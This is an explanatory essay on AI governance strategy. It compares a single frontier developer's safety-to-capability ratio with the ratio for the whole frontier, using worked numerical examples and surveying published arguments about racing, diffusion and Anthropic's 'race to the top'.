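# Whose safety-to-capability ratio matters: one AI developer's or the whole frontier's

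## What the safety-to-capability ratio is and whose it can be

The safety-to-capability ratio is a way of judging progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by how well people can make AI systems safe relative to what those systems can do. The ratio can describe a single company or all the companies that build the most advanced models taken together. A company may improve its own ratio while the ratio of the whole field gets worse. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about which of the two ratios a company building the most advanced models should try to raise.

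### Capability and safety

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its capability is what it can do across ordinary tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" for such things as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its skill at making a series of decisions in typical environments. Good conduct is separate from capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. Someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and they see no reason to expect otherwise of a machine.

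Capability is hard to quantify. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. But a modern model acquires its abilities in two stages. During pretraining it learns to predict a very large body of text, and during reinforcement learning it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in reply that perplexity covers only pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Models with similar perplexity can therefore differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss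 (perplexity in another form) but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each splits text into pieces in its own way and trains on its own data, and both choices affect the score. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the measure's obvious problems but still describes the measure as highly useful. A company could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

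Safety has at least two parts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call a system safe if it reliably works as intended and secure if it offers little scope for misuse or subversion. In the safety-to-capability ratio, "safety" covers both, and it means an ability that people have: the methods, tools and skilled staff with which they can make a model behave well and find out when it does not. Hendrycks and Mazeika sort the research that builds this ability into four areas:

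- robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations;
- monitoring, which helps people detect misuse and hidden or unexpected behaviour;
- alignment, which makes the models themselves less hazardous, for instance less dishonest or less inclined to seek power;
- systemic safety, which reduces dangers in the surroundings of a model, such as malicious applications.

Using this ability involves a safety tax, also called the alignment tax, which is the extra expense, delay or lost performance of building a system safely. Askell and her co-authors describe these burdens of responsible development without using the term. A careful company pays for testing and research that a careless one skips. It may reach the market later and lose the advantages of being first. It may have to accept a weaker product, such as a self-driving car with a limited speed, or give up a lucrative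 one altogether. They add that being first is not always profitable, since latecomers can benefit from the leader's research, and that a company loses less from delay when it is not.

Neither capability nor safety has an agreed unit, so the numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative and do not measure any real company.

### Why people compare the two

Capability alone is a poor guide to danger because a more intelligent model can more easily avoid mistakes but can also do more damage if it acts destructively or if someone directs it to. Safety scores alone also mislead, as Hendrycks and Mazeika explain with three imaginary models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on a safety test. Models B and C both get the better score, but B is no more capable than A, while C is more capable all round. Someone who looked only at the safety test would rate B and C as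 equal successes, even though C's extra capability may create dangers that the test does not cover. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect a capabilities externality.

Anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike the model's training data, is a standard safety goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the anomaly detection of a range of image-recognition models against their ordinary accuracy and found that the two tend to rise together. A team can therefore report better anomaly detection merely because it built a better model, without making the model any safer than it would have been by default. Their plot also shows that a method can improve detection without much change in accuracy. They ask safety researchers to measure a method's effects on both safety and capability, and to show that safety improved relative to capability.

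Pachocki's proposal relies on the same comparison, because it would make how capable a model may become depend on how much safety has been achieved. He wants developers to commit to common limits on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a definite milestone.

All of this assumes that one can tell safety work from capability work, and often one cannot do so cleanly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define capability work for a scheme that would restrict the computing power companies spend on making models more capable. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification, and they chose to risk counting harmless work as capability work rather than let capability work pass as something else.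 They also considered counting everything an AI company does as capability work. That would be simple and hard to evade, but it would remove the allowance that lets a company spend its remaining computing power on safety.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of comparing protective with dangerous progress is older than today's AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named it differential technological development. He reasoned that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, because the world has many independent powers and limited means of monitoring them. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He therefore proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial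 technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this means promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many independent powers have the means of attack.

Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, so he was not arguing for slower AI. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help with the other threats.

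In the same passage, Bostrom noted that how far "we" can affect the pace of technology depends on how one defines "we". He also wrote that an advance which helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it, in which case it is a benefit to the extent that it widens that country's technological lead over potential enemies. A trusted party's lead can therefore count as a benefit even when the worldwide balance between attack and defence does not change. The argument for having a careful AI developer in the lead applies the same reasoning to companies.

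Twenty years later Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the idea to AI research, where the hazardous technology and the protection against it come from the same field and often from the same experiment. They suggested that safety researchers should improve "a safety-capabilities ratio", and that the more cautious among them should avoid adding to general capabilities at all. They were thinking mainly of individual research projects. Their test does not show whether a project's benefits stay with the company that ran it, so anyone applying the idea to companies must decide which companies to include in the ratio, a decision Hendrycks and Mazeika did not have to make.

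### One company or the whole frontier

A frontier developer is a company or group building AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly qualify. Whether others do depends on how close to that level a developer must be. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available closed models with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. Kimi and Ergo are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. A sum over the frontier should probably include Moonshot, which lags by about three months, but Amazon's lag of about six months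 makes its inclusion more doubtful. Raschka's figures cover only public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The developer's ratio is the safety-to-capability ratio inside one company. It is the ratio that the company's managers know most about and can influence most directly. Some of the information needed to estimate it is becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures cover only Anthropic, so they cannot show whether a rival has comparable oversight.

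Unless stated otherwise, the frontier-wide ratio is the total safety of all frontier developers divided by their total capability. It could also be defined, for example, as the average of the companies' separate ratios, or as the ratio of the least careful company. An average would give a small company as much weight as a large one. Using only the least careful company's ratio would make sense if a single failure anywhere could be disastrous for everyone. The ratio of totals counts every gain in safety and capability at any company, though it can look good even when one company is reckless, if several others are careful.

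One developer can change the frontier-wide ratio by much more than its own share of the total, because its methods can spread to other developers. Diffusion is the spread of a method or ability from the developer that had it first to others, for instance through published papers or staff who change employers. Both safety methods and capability methods can diffuse. If a rival finds the same method independently, that is not diffusion, even if the two companies end up with equally strong models.

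A company that takes safety seriously might find a way to train models to follow long chains of reasoning more reliably. Its safety team wants the new method because a model that reasons better could read through the records of what other models have done and flag suspicious behaviour that human reviewers miss. The method would also make the company's next product better at programming, research and most other things customers pay for. This is model C in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms. They describe a similar case from real research, where developers trained language models on human preferences, which some regard as a safety goal. Because users prefer smarter models, the training tended to make the models smarter too.

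The managers might first consider their own company's ratio. Suppose they expect the method to double what the safety team can check and make their models 10% more capable. The company's ratio would then rise steeply, and the method would look well worth using. Refusing it would leave the safety team with weaker tools and would not stop other companies from working on stronger models.

To judge by the frontier-wide ratio, the managers have to estimate whether rivals will get the method and what they will do with it, which the company's own records don't show. The product use pays for itself, but the safety use carries a safety tax, since someone has to build the review system, run it and hold back a release when it finds a problem. A rival that adopts the method for its products and skips the review adds capability to the total and almost no safety. If several large rivals do so, they can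 outweigh everything the first company gained. Rivals might also hurry their own releases after seeing a better product, even if they learn nothing about how it works. The estimate can also be more favorable. If the review system is cheap and the company shares it, safety may spread along with capability. If rivals were a few weeks from finding the training method themselves, the company's decision changes little except who has it first.

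People who judge by the careful developer's ratio would approve the advance if it leaves that company better able to keep its own models safe at the level of capability they have reached. People who judge by the whole frontier's ratio would approve it only if the frontier has more safety per unit of capability than it would have had without the advance, after the method has spread and rivals have responded.

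## How one developer's ratio can rise while the frontier-wide ratio falls

Suppose three developers make up the whole frontier. Developer A has 4 units of safety and 10 of capability, so its ratio is 0.400. B and C each have 2 units of safety and 10 of capability, a ratio of 0.200. Together the three have 8 units of safety and 30 of capability, so the frontier-wide ratio is 0.267.

A then makes an advance that helps both its safety team and its product. It gains 1 unit of safety and 2 of capability, which brings its own ratio to 5/12, or 0.417.

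A's ratio rose because A added 0.5 units of safety per unit of capability, which is above its existing ratio of 0.4. This rate is easy to confuse with the ratio itself. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that it was important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". A developer could achieve this while its overall ratio falls. If A added 0.1 units of safety per unit of capability last year and 0.2 this year, its rate would have doubled, but its overall ratio would have fallen in both years because both rates are below 0.4.

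Whether the frontier-wide ratio also rises depends on what B and C do and on how one measures it. It can fall if A's advance spreads without the safety that came with it, if rivals hurry to keep up, if the measure counts only the highest capability anywhere, or if the less careful developers grow faster than A.

### Diffusion

Suppose B and C learn A's method and use it in their products. Each gains the full 2 units of capability but only a tenth of the safety gain, 0.1 units, because neither builds the review system that A built with the method. Total safety is now 9.2 and total capability is 36, so the frontier-wide ratio has fallen from 0.267 to 0.256. A's ratio is still 0.417, while B's and C's have each dropped to 0.175.

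To find the general condition, let s be A's gain in safety, c its gain in capability and n the number of developers. Each of the n − 1 rivals copies a share dS of the safety gain and a share dC of the capability gain. Total safety then grows by s(1 + (n − 1)dS) and total capability by c(1 + (n − 1)dC). The frontier-wide ratio R rises only if the first amount divided by the second is greater than R, just as a student's average rises only with a mark above it. Rearranged, the condition is:

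s/c > R × (1 + (n − 1)dC) / (1 + (n − 1)dS)

The fraction on the right is the factor by which diffusion raises the safety per unit of capability that A's advance needs to keep the frontier's ratio from falling. In the example it is 3/1.2, or 2.5, so the advance needed 0.667 units of safety per unit of capability and had only 0.5. Any advance with between 0.4 and 0.667 units of safety per unit of capability would raise A's ratio and lower the frontier's.

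If safety and capability spread equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the amount of copying doesn't affect whether the frontier-wide ratio rises. If B and C had copied all of both gains, the ratio would have risen to 11/36, or 0.306. The ratio falls when the share of the safety gain they copy is far enough below the share of the capability gain they copy. If they copied the full capability gain, they would have to copy 30% of the safety gain to keep the ratio at 0.267. If they copied only a tenth of the safety gain, the ratio would not fall as long as they copied no more than 62.5% of the capability gain.

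The fraction also depends on the number of rivals. With ten developers and the same shares, it is about 5.3, and it approaches 10 as the number of developers grows, because A's own gain becomes negligible compared with the copies. An advance that adds safety and no capability passes the test regardless of how many rivals there are or how little of it they copy, which further supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to avoid capability side effects.

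The real values of dC and dS are uncertain and change over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models what happens when developers get more out of the same computing power. More of them can then reach any given level of capability, and each can reach a higher level than before. The developer with the largest budget reaches a new capability first. One with a moderate budget reaches it later, after further efficiency gains, and by then the leader can do more. So dC might be close to 0 in the first month and close to 1 two years later, even though A never loses its lead. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "highly dubious" that a team could reliably sustain a large advantage over the whole field.

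A itself may be partly responsible for a low dS. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies may keep safety findings to themselves because a technique would be expensive to implement or because the research could bring bad publicity. Their competitors then release models that the unpublished findings would have made safer. If A is withholding such findings, it could raise dS just by publishing them.

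Both shares should count only what rivals gain because of A, so a method that B would have found on its own a month later counts only for that month.

### Competitive response

Now suppose that A keeps the advance private, and that B and C learn nothing and change nothing. Total safety is 9 and total capability 32, so the frontier-wide ratio rises to 0.281. A short proof shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Let S be total safety and K total capability before the advance. The change in the frontier-wide ratio is:

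(S + s)/(K + c) − S/K = (sK − cS) / (K(K + c))

The denominator is positive, so for any gain in capability, the frontier-wide ratio rises exactly when s/c is greater than S/K. By the same calculation, A's ratio rises exactly when s/c is greater than A's starting ratio. If A started at or above the frontier-wide ratio, any s/c high enough to raise A's ratio also raises the frontier-wide ratio. If A gained safety and no capability, both ratios rise. So without diffusion or any response from rivals, a gain that improves the ratio of a developer already at or above the frontier-wide ratio cannot lower the frontier-wide ratio.

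The proof does not cover a developer whose ratio is below the frontier-wide ratio. If B gains 0.5 units of safety and 2 units of capability, its own ratio rises from 0.200 to 0.208, but the frontier-wide ratio falls from 0.2667 to 0.2656.

The proof also assumes that rivals don't react. Suppose B and C notice that A's product has improved but don't know how A did it. Each buys more computing power and adds 2 units of capability but no safety. The frontier-wide ratio falls to 9/36, or 0.250. A much weaker reaction would also cancel A's contribution, since the ratio drops below its starting point once each rival adds more than 0.875 units of capability, less than half of what A gained. Rivals could also cut safety, for example by moving staff from testing to product work. If each lost more than about 0.23 units of safety, the ratio would fall below its starting point even though only A had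 become more capable.

Diffusion and competitive response lead to almost the same totals here (9.2/36 and 9/36), and people often call both "race dynamics", but they need different remedies. In diffusion, rivals learn how A made its advance, and they benefit even if they have no interest in racing. In competitive response, they learn at most that A is ahead, and they fund the extra capability themselves. A can limit diffusion with better security or by publishing less, but rivals can still react to a product they can see. An agreement among rivals not to hurry would prevent that reaction, but they could still use any method they had already copied.

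Economists separate the same two effects in ordinary industries. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses data on US firms to measure separately the knowledge that firms gain from each other's research and the business they lose to each other. It finds that the knowledge effect is larger, and estimates that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. These figures measure economic value, not how safety would spread, but they are a reason not to treat diffusion as a minor effect.

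*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes close to isolating competitive response, because players could see what their opponent did but could not copy any technology. The main analysis covers 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

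Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held up. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. The second result was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a disaster at one AI company could harm its rivals and everyone else.

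Theory does not settle how rivals will react. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) studies what happens when competitors learn how capable the others are. In its model, competitors who find they are nearly level cut corners to win, while those who find a wide gap compete less. A small visible lead for A might therefore be more dangerous than a large one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience at no cost.

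How rivals react when one company slows down can also depend on how much they stand to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. If one company slows slightly, its rivals also slow when the prize is large compared with what each company keeps whether or not it wins, and they speed up when the prize is smaller. With three companies, the threshold is a prize three times that amount. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, so rivals there do not react to a small change.

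Diffusion can also alter the competitive response, so one cannot always calculate the two effects separately and add them. In Gan's model, a company goes faster than the group as a whole would choose because speed improves its chance of winning the prize and because it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If every company published its capability findings at once, both reasons would disappear. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would move all of them forward together, so each would weigh all the added danger against its own benefit from arriving sooner. The companies would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In Gan's illustrative numbers, this would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

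Complete copying could therefore help even where the diffusion condition implies that it hurts, because it would remove the incentive for further capability gains. Gan warns that real publication falls well short of this ideal. Findings come out late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read whatever the others publish.

Safety gains can also lead companies to go faster. When Gan modeled a 25% increase in the productivity of every company's safety research, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the companies had kept their pace. But they sped up in response to the lower danger, and the chance fell only to 66%. In the three-developer example, B and C might respond to A's safety work by building more capability than they otherwise would have, even if they copied that work in full.

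### Measuring capability at its highest point

A can lower the frontier-wide ratio on its own if we define that ratio as the developers' average safety divided by the highest capability any of them has reached. This measure also starts at 0.267, since all three developers have a capability of 10. After A's private gain, average safety is 3 and the highest capability is 12, so the ratio falls to 0.250, whereas the ratio of totals rose to 0.281.

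The difference arises because A's capability gain counts in full, while averaging divides its safety gain by three. A would have needed to add 0.8 units of safety per unit of capability to keep this ratio steady. Copying also affects this measure differently. If B and C copied A's method and reached a capability of 12, the highest capability would not change. The small amount of safety they copied would raise the ratio from 0.250 to 0.256, so copying would be slightly beneficial by this measure.

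This measure makes sense if the danger depends on the most capable model anywhere and everyone shares the same protection against it. For example, if a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the danger begins when someone first misuses one like it, and the damage depends on how fast people everywhere can repair their systems. A second developer with an equally strong model adds little to that danger, and A's own safety work helps only as far as it improves those shared defences.

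*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes both assumptions. In its model of two firms, risk depends on how far the more capable firm is above a common safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the leader is below it, but when the leader is above it, both firms face a possible disaster that would permanently end their profits. The follower adds no risk by catching up, so in the cautious outcome it develops at full speed while the leader advances to a certain point and then waits. The model uses the difference between capability and safety instead of a ratio, but a private gain by the leader increases the danger in the same way.

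The measure works poorly when each developer depends on its own safety work. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a simple model in which every developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built or released so far) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it can build or release safely). Each developer has to keep its capability within its own safety range. Published research and stronger defences in society can extend everyone's range, but safety staff at B do not supervise the models at A. A therefore has 5 units of safety to manage a capability of 12, and the average of 3 is not useful for judging A. It makes more sense to check the developers one at a time, starting with those that have the least safety for their capability. A's private gain leaves the ratios of B and C at 0.200, while diffusion lowers them to 0.175.

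### Composition

The ratio of totals can fall even when every developer's own ratio improves. Suppose A makes the same advance as before and keeps it private. Independently of A, B and C double their capability and slightly more than double their safety.

| Developer | Safety and capability before | Ratio before | Safety and capability after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 10 | 0.400 | 5 and 12 | 0.417 |
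| B | 2 and 10 | 0.200 | 4.2 and 20 | 0.210 |
| C | 2 and 10 | 0.200 | 4.2 and 20 | 0.210 |
| All three | 8 and 30 | 0.267 | 13.4 and 52 | 0.258 |

The frontier-wide ratio is an average of the developers' ratios, weighted by capability. A's share of total capability fell from 33% to 23%, so its good ratio now counts for less. If the shares had stayed the same, the improvements at the three companies would have raised the frontier-wide ratio to 0.279. All three management teams could accurately report progress at their own company even though the frontier-wide ratio fell. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

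Safety work might itself cause such a shift. The online essay *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that without regulation, only cautious companies will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down. Reckless companies would skip the safeguards, attract more investment and use their stronger models to speed up their own research. The companies with the lowest standards would then take the lead. The essay recommends more work on policy, so that safety requirements slow every company.

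The argument depends on the safety tax being large enough to change who leads. The essay calls the claim that caution slows a company down perhaps its weakest premise, and admits that the top companies have similar capabilities so far despite their different attitudes to safety. It doesn't measure the tax. If safeguards take little time and money, or if customers prefer safer products, cautious companies could keep or even increase their share.

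New companies can also change the frontier's composition. If a fourth developer joins the original three with 1 unit of safety and 10 of capability, the frontier-wide ratio drops from 0.267 to 0.225 even though the other three have not changed. The added competition may also make the original three behave worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In the model, adding firms shifts a fixed pool of industry resources from safety toward speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

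A can also raise the frontier-wide ratio through composition, because its own ratio is higher than that of B and C combined. If A left the frontier, the ratio for B and C would be 0.200. If A instead doubled both its safety and its capability while B and C stayed the same, its own ratio would remain 0.400, but the frontier-wide ratio would rise to 12/40, or 0.300. Total capability would be a third higher, so whether this made anyone safer would depend on whether the ratio or total capability matters more for the danger.

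## The case for improving one careful developer's ratio

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), is the fullest recent defence of keeping a careful company at the frontier. The essay and Anthropic's earlier statements contain several arguments that people often conflate. Some would justify improving Anthropic's own ratio even if no other company became safer as a result. Amodei relies most on the argument that Anthropic's good practice is a way to make the whole industry safer, which justifies improving the ratio only if other companies do become safer.

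### Powerful AI is coming anyway

Amodei was a biologist before he moved into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research. He recalls that the risks soon made him ask whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer is that the danger isn't fixed but depends on how developers train and test their models, what safeguards they add and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Since a fair number of others can build powerful AI, a careful developer that stays out leaves those choices to them. Anthropic has called its decision to take part "a calculated bet", in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

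The bet can succeed only if AI would arrive at about the same time whether or not the careful company takes part. Developers must also differ enough in how careful they are to affect the danger, and the company must stay careful once it is competing for customers and investors.

Amodei (2026) makes a version of the argument about governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This version depends on who controls the technology as well as on how safe it is. In his view, an authoritarian state with excellent safety methods would still be the wrong leader. Bostrom similarly counted a technological lead as a benefit only when a responsible country held it.

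One can accept this argument without caring about the frontier-wide ratio. In the three-developer example, suppose that one developer gains 1 unit of safety and 2 of capability, and that these gains don't spread to the others. The frontier-wide ratio will be 9/32, or 0.281, whichever developer it is. But the most capable developer's ratio will be 0.417 if A makes the gains and 0.250 if B does. Anyone who thinks the leader's conduct decides the outcome should therefore prefer that A make them.

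Critics mostly dispute the word "anyway". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race. That makes it harder for the company to treat the race as something external, since its rivals are reacting partly to its own products and spending. AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says he does not know whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

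Amodei would say that he is trying to change them. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and slow the whole frontier. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. This is a reasonable answer to Soares, but it concedes something to Karpf. If a law can slow every company, the schedule is not fixed, and what the careful company does to get that law passed may matter more than its place in the race.

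### Safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic thought many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems could make little progress on them. Some safety methods also work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger.

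The company added that ordinary customer access to another developer's model is not enough. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, requires the model itself, as do experiments with further training.

Anthropic admitted that this forces "a difficult trade-off". Safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. But a developer a few months behind the leader could still do most of the research that the document describes, so the argument supports being near the frontier much better than it supports leading it. The argument also doesn't favour either ratio by itself, because the resulting methods raise the company's own ratio if it keeps them private and may raise everyone's if it publishes them.

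The argument has also weakened because good models are now available to people who do not build them. In Raschka's December 2026 comparison, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. An outside laboratory with enough computing power can examine the open-weight model's internals and train it further, the kind of access Anthropic said was missing. Defenders can reply that new problems tend to appear first in the newest models, some of which the public never sees. They can also cite Anthropic's other reason for building its own systems, that somebody has to put the latest safety research into real products quickly. An outside laboratory can't do that for a company's models.

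In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak also points out that the document does not discuss the incentives that would push the company, its funders and its staff to speed up, or how its actions would affect other laboratories. Matuschak asks why those laboratories would pay any attention to the safety work Anthropic published. Anthropic did partly address the spread of capabilities by generally not publishing its capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. But the document has very little on how rivals would respond to a strong competitor, or on why safety methods would spread.

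### A lead can be spent on safety

A company with a long enough lead can stop improving its models at a dangerous point and move its staff, computing power and AI systems onto safety research without being overtaken. If it were level with its rivals, it would fall behind as soon as it stopped.

Suppose that developer A has made its private gain and has 5 units of safety and 12 of capability. B and C each have 2 units of safety and 10 of capability, and each adds 1 unit of capability a month but no safety, so A has a two-month lead. If A stops its capability work and adds half a unit of safety a month, it will have 6 units of safety when the others catch up, and its ratio will have risen from 0.417 to 0.500. Over the same two months, the frontier-wide ratio will fall from 0.281 to 0.278 because B and C keep adding capability. Someone who holds this argument can accept that fall, because the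 lead is meant to let A get through the dangerous stage safely before anyone else reaches it, and A's ratio is the one that matters for that purpose.

In the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that its real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then pause "to burn its lead on alignment research". The company would then finish the process of AI improving AI and gamble on a "pivotal act", a step that decisively changes the world's situation. Amodei does not describe the strategy this way, and he denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

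CA23 gives the plan some credit, because making the world permanently safe from such threats is very hard and this is one of very few fully worked-out plans for doing it. But CA23 also expects Anthropic to have a usable lead of less than a month. In the example above, a half-month lead would add only a quarter of a unit to A's safety and bring its ratio to 0.438. However, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up a large part of "a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos models. Even if he is right about the size of that lead, a company cannot count on having another one at the critical moment, and it also has to recognise that moment.

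It then has to be willing to stop. Two commitments Anthropic made in November 2026 give some idea of how much time it will currently give up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days inadequate almost beyond words. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days.

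Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment and a small first step, and he wants the law to require a longer one of 60 to 90 days. It is understandable for a company to wait less time when it acts alone if it fears being overtaken. But according to the argument from a lead, a company in front can wait alone without being overtaken, so the short period suggests either that Anthropic's lead is small or that it is saving most of its lead for later.

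### Good practice spreads

In his November essay, Amodei puts the most weight on what he calls the race to the top. He writes that Anthropic was founded on the theory that it could greatly reduce the risk "for everyone in the industry" and not only from its own models. Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published. Responsible practices would attract talented people, which would encourage competitors to adopt similar practices. Detailed public analyses of risk would help society oversee the whole industry.

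Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. The companies don't need to share technical knowledge for this to work. Competition increases safety effort here because a rival that ignores the practice loses staff it wanted.

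Amodei judges success by whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He therefore accepts the frontier-wide standard and treats the company's own ratio as a means of meeting it. If rivals copied Anthropic's capabilities but ignored its safety practices, the race to the top would have failed, however good Anthropic's own ratio was. Someone who only wanted a careful developer in the lead could still be satisfied with that outcome.

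By that standard, the strategy has a drawback because, as Amodei himself says, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the three-developer example, if A's lead prompted B and C to match its capability gain, A's good practice would have to get each of them to add 0.3 units of safety just to keep the frontier-wide ratio where it started.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is making a bad trade. In his view, it is racing toward superintelligence so that it can lead the "race to the top" on safety, which draws other companies into both races. This might be acceptable if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough, but Mowshowitz considers them woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can run the race to the top from second place or a tie for first.

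Amodei agrees with the last point in a footnote, saying that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully. The benefits of being near the frontier therefore do not justify leading it. Amodei's case for leading depends on the extra influence of first place outweighing the extra acceleration, but he estimates neither. He argues instead that Anthropic's record over six years supports the strategy as a whole, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission.

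The recruitment story is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. It is one executive's account and doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think they should, which would give the other company a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

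### From near the frontier to first place

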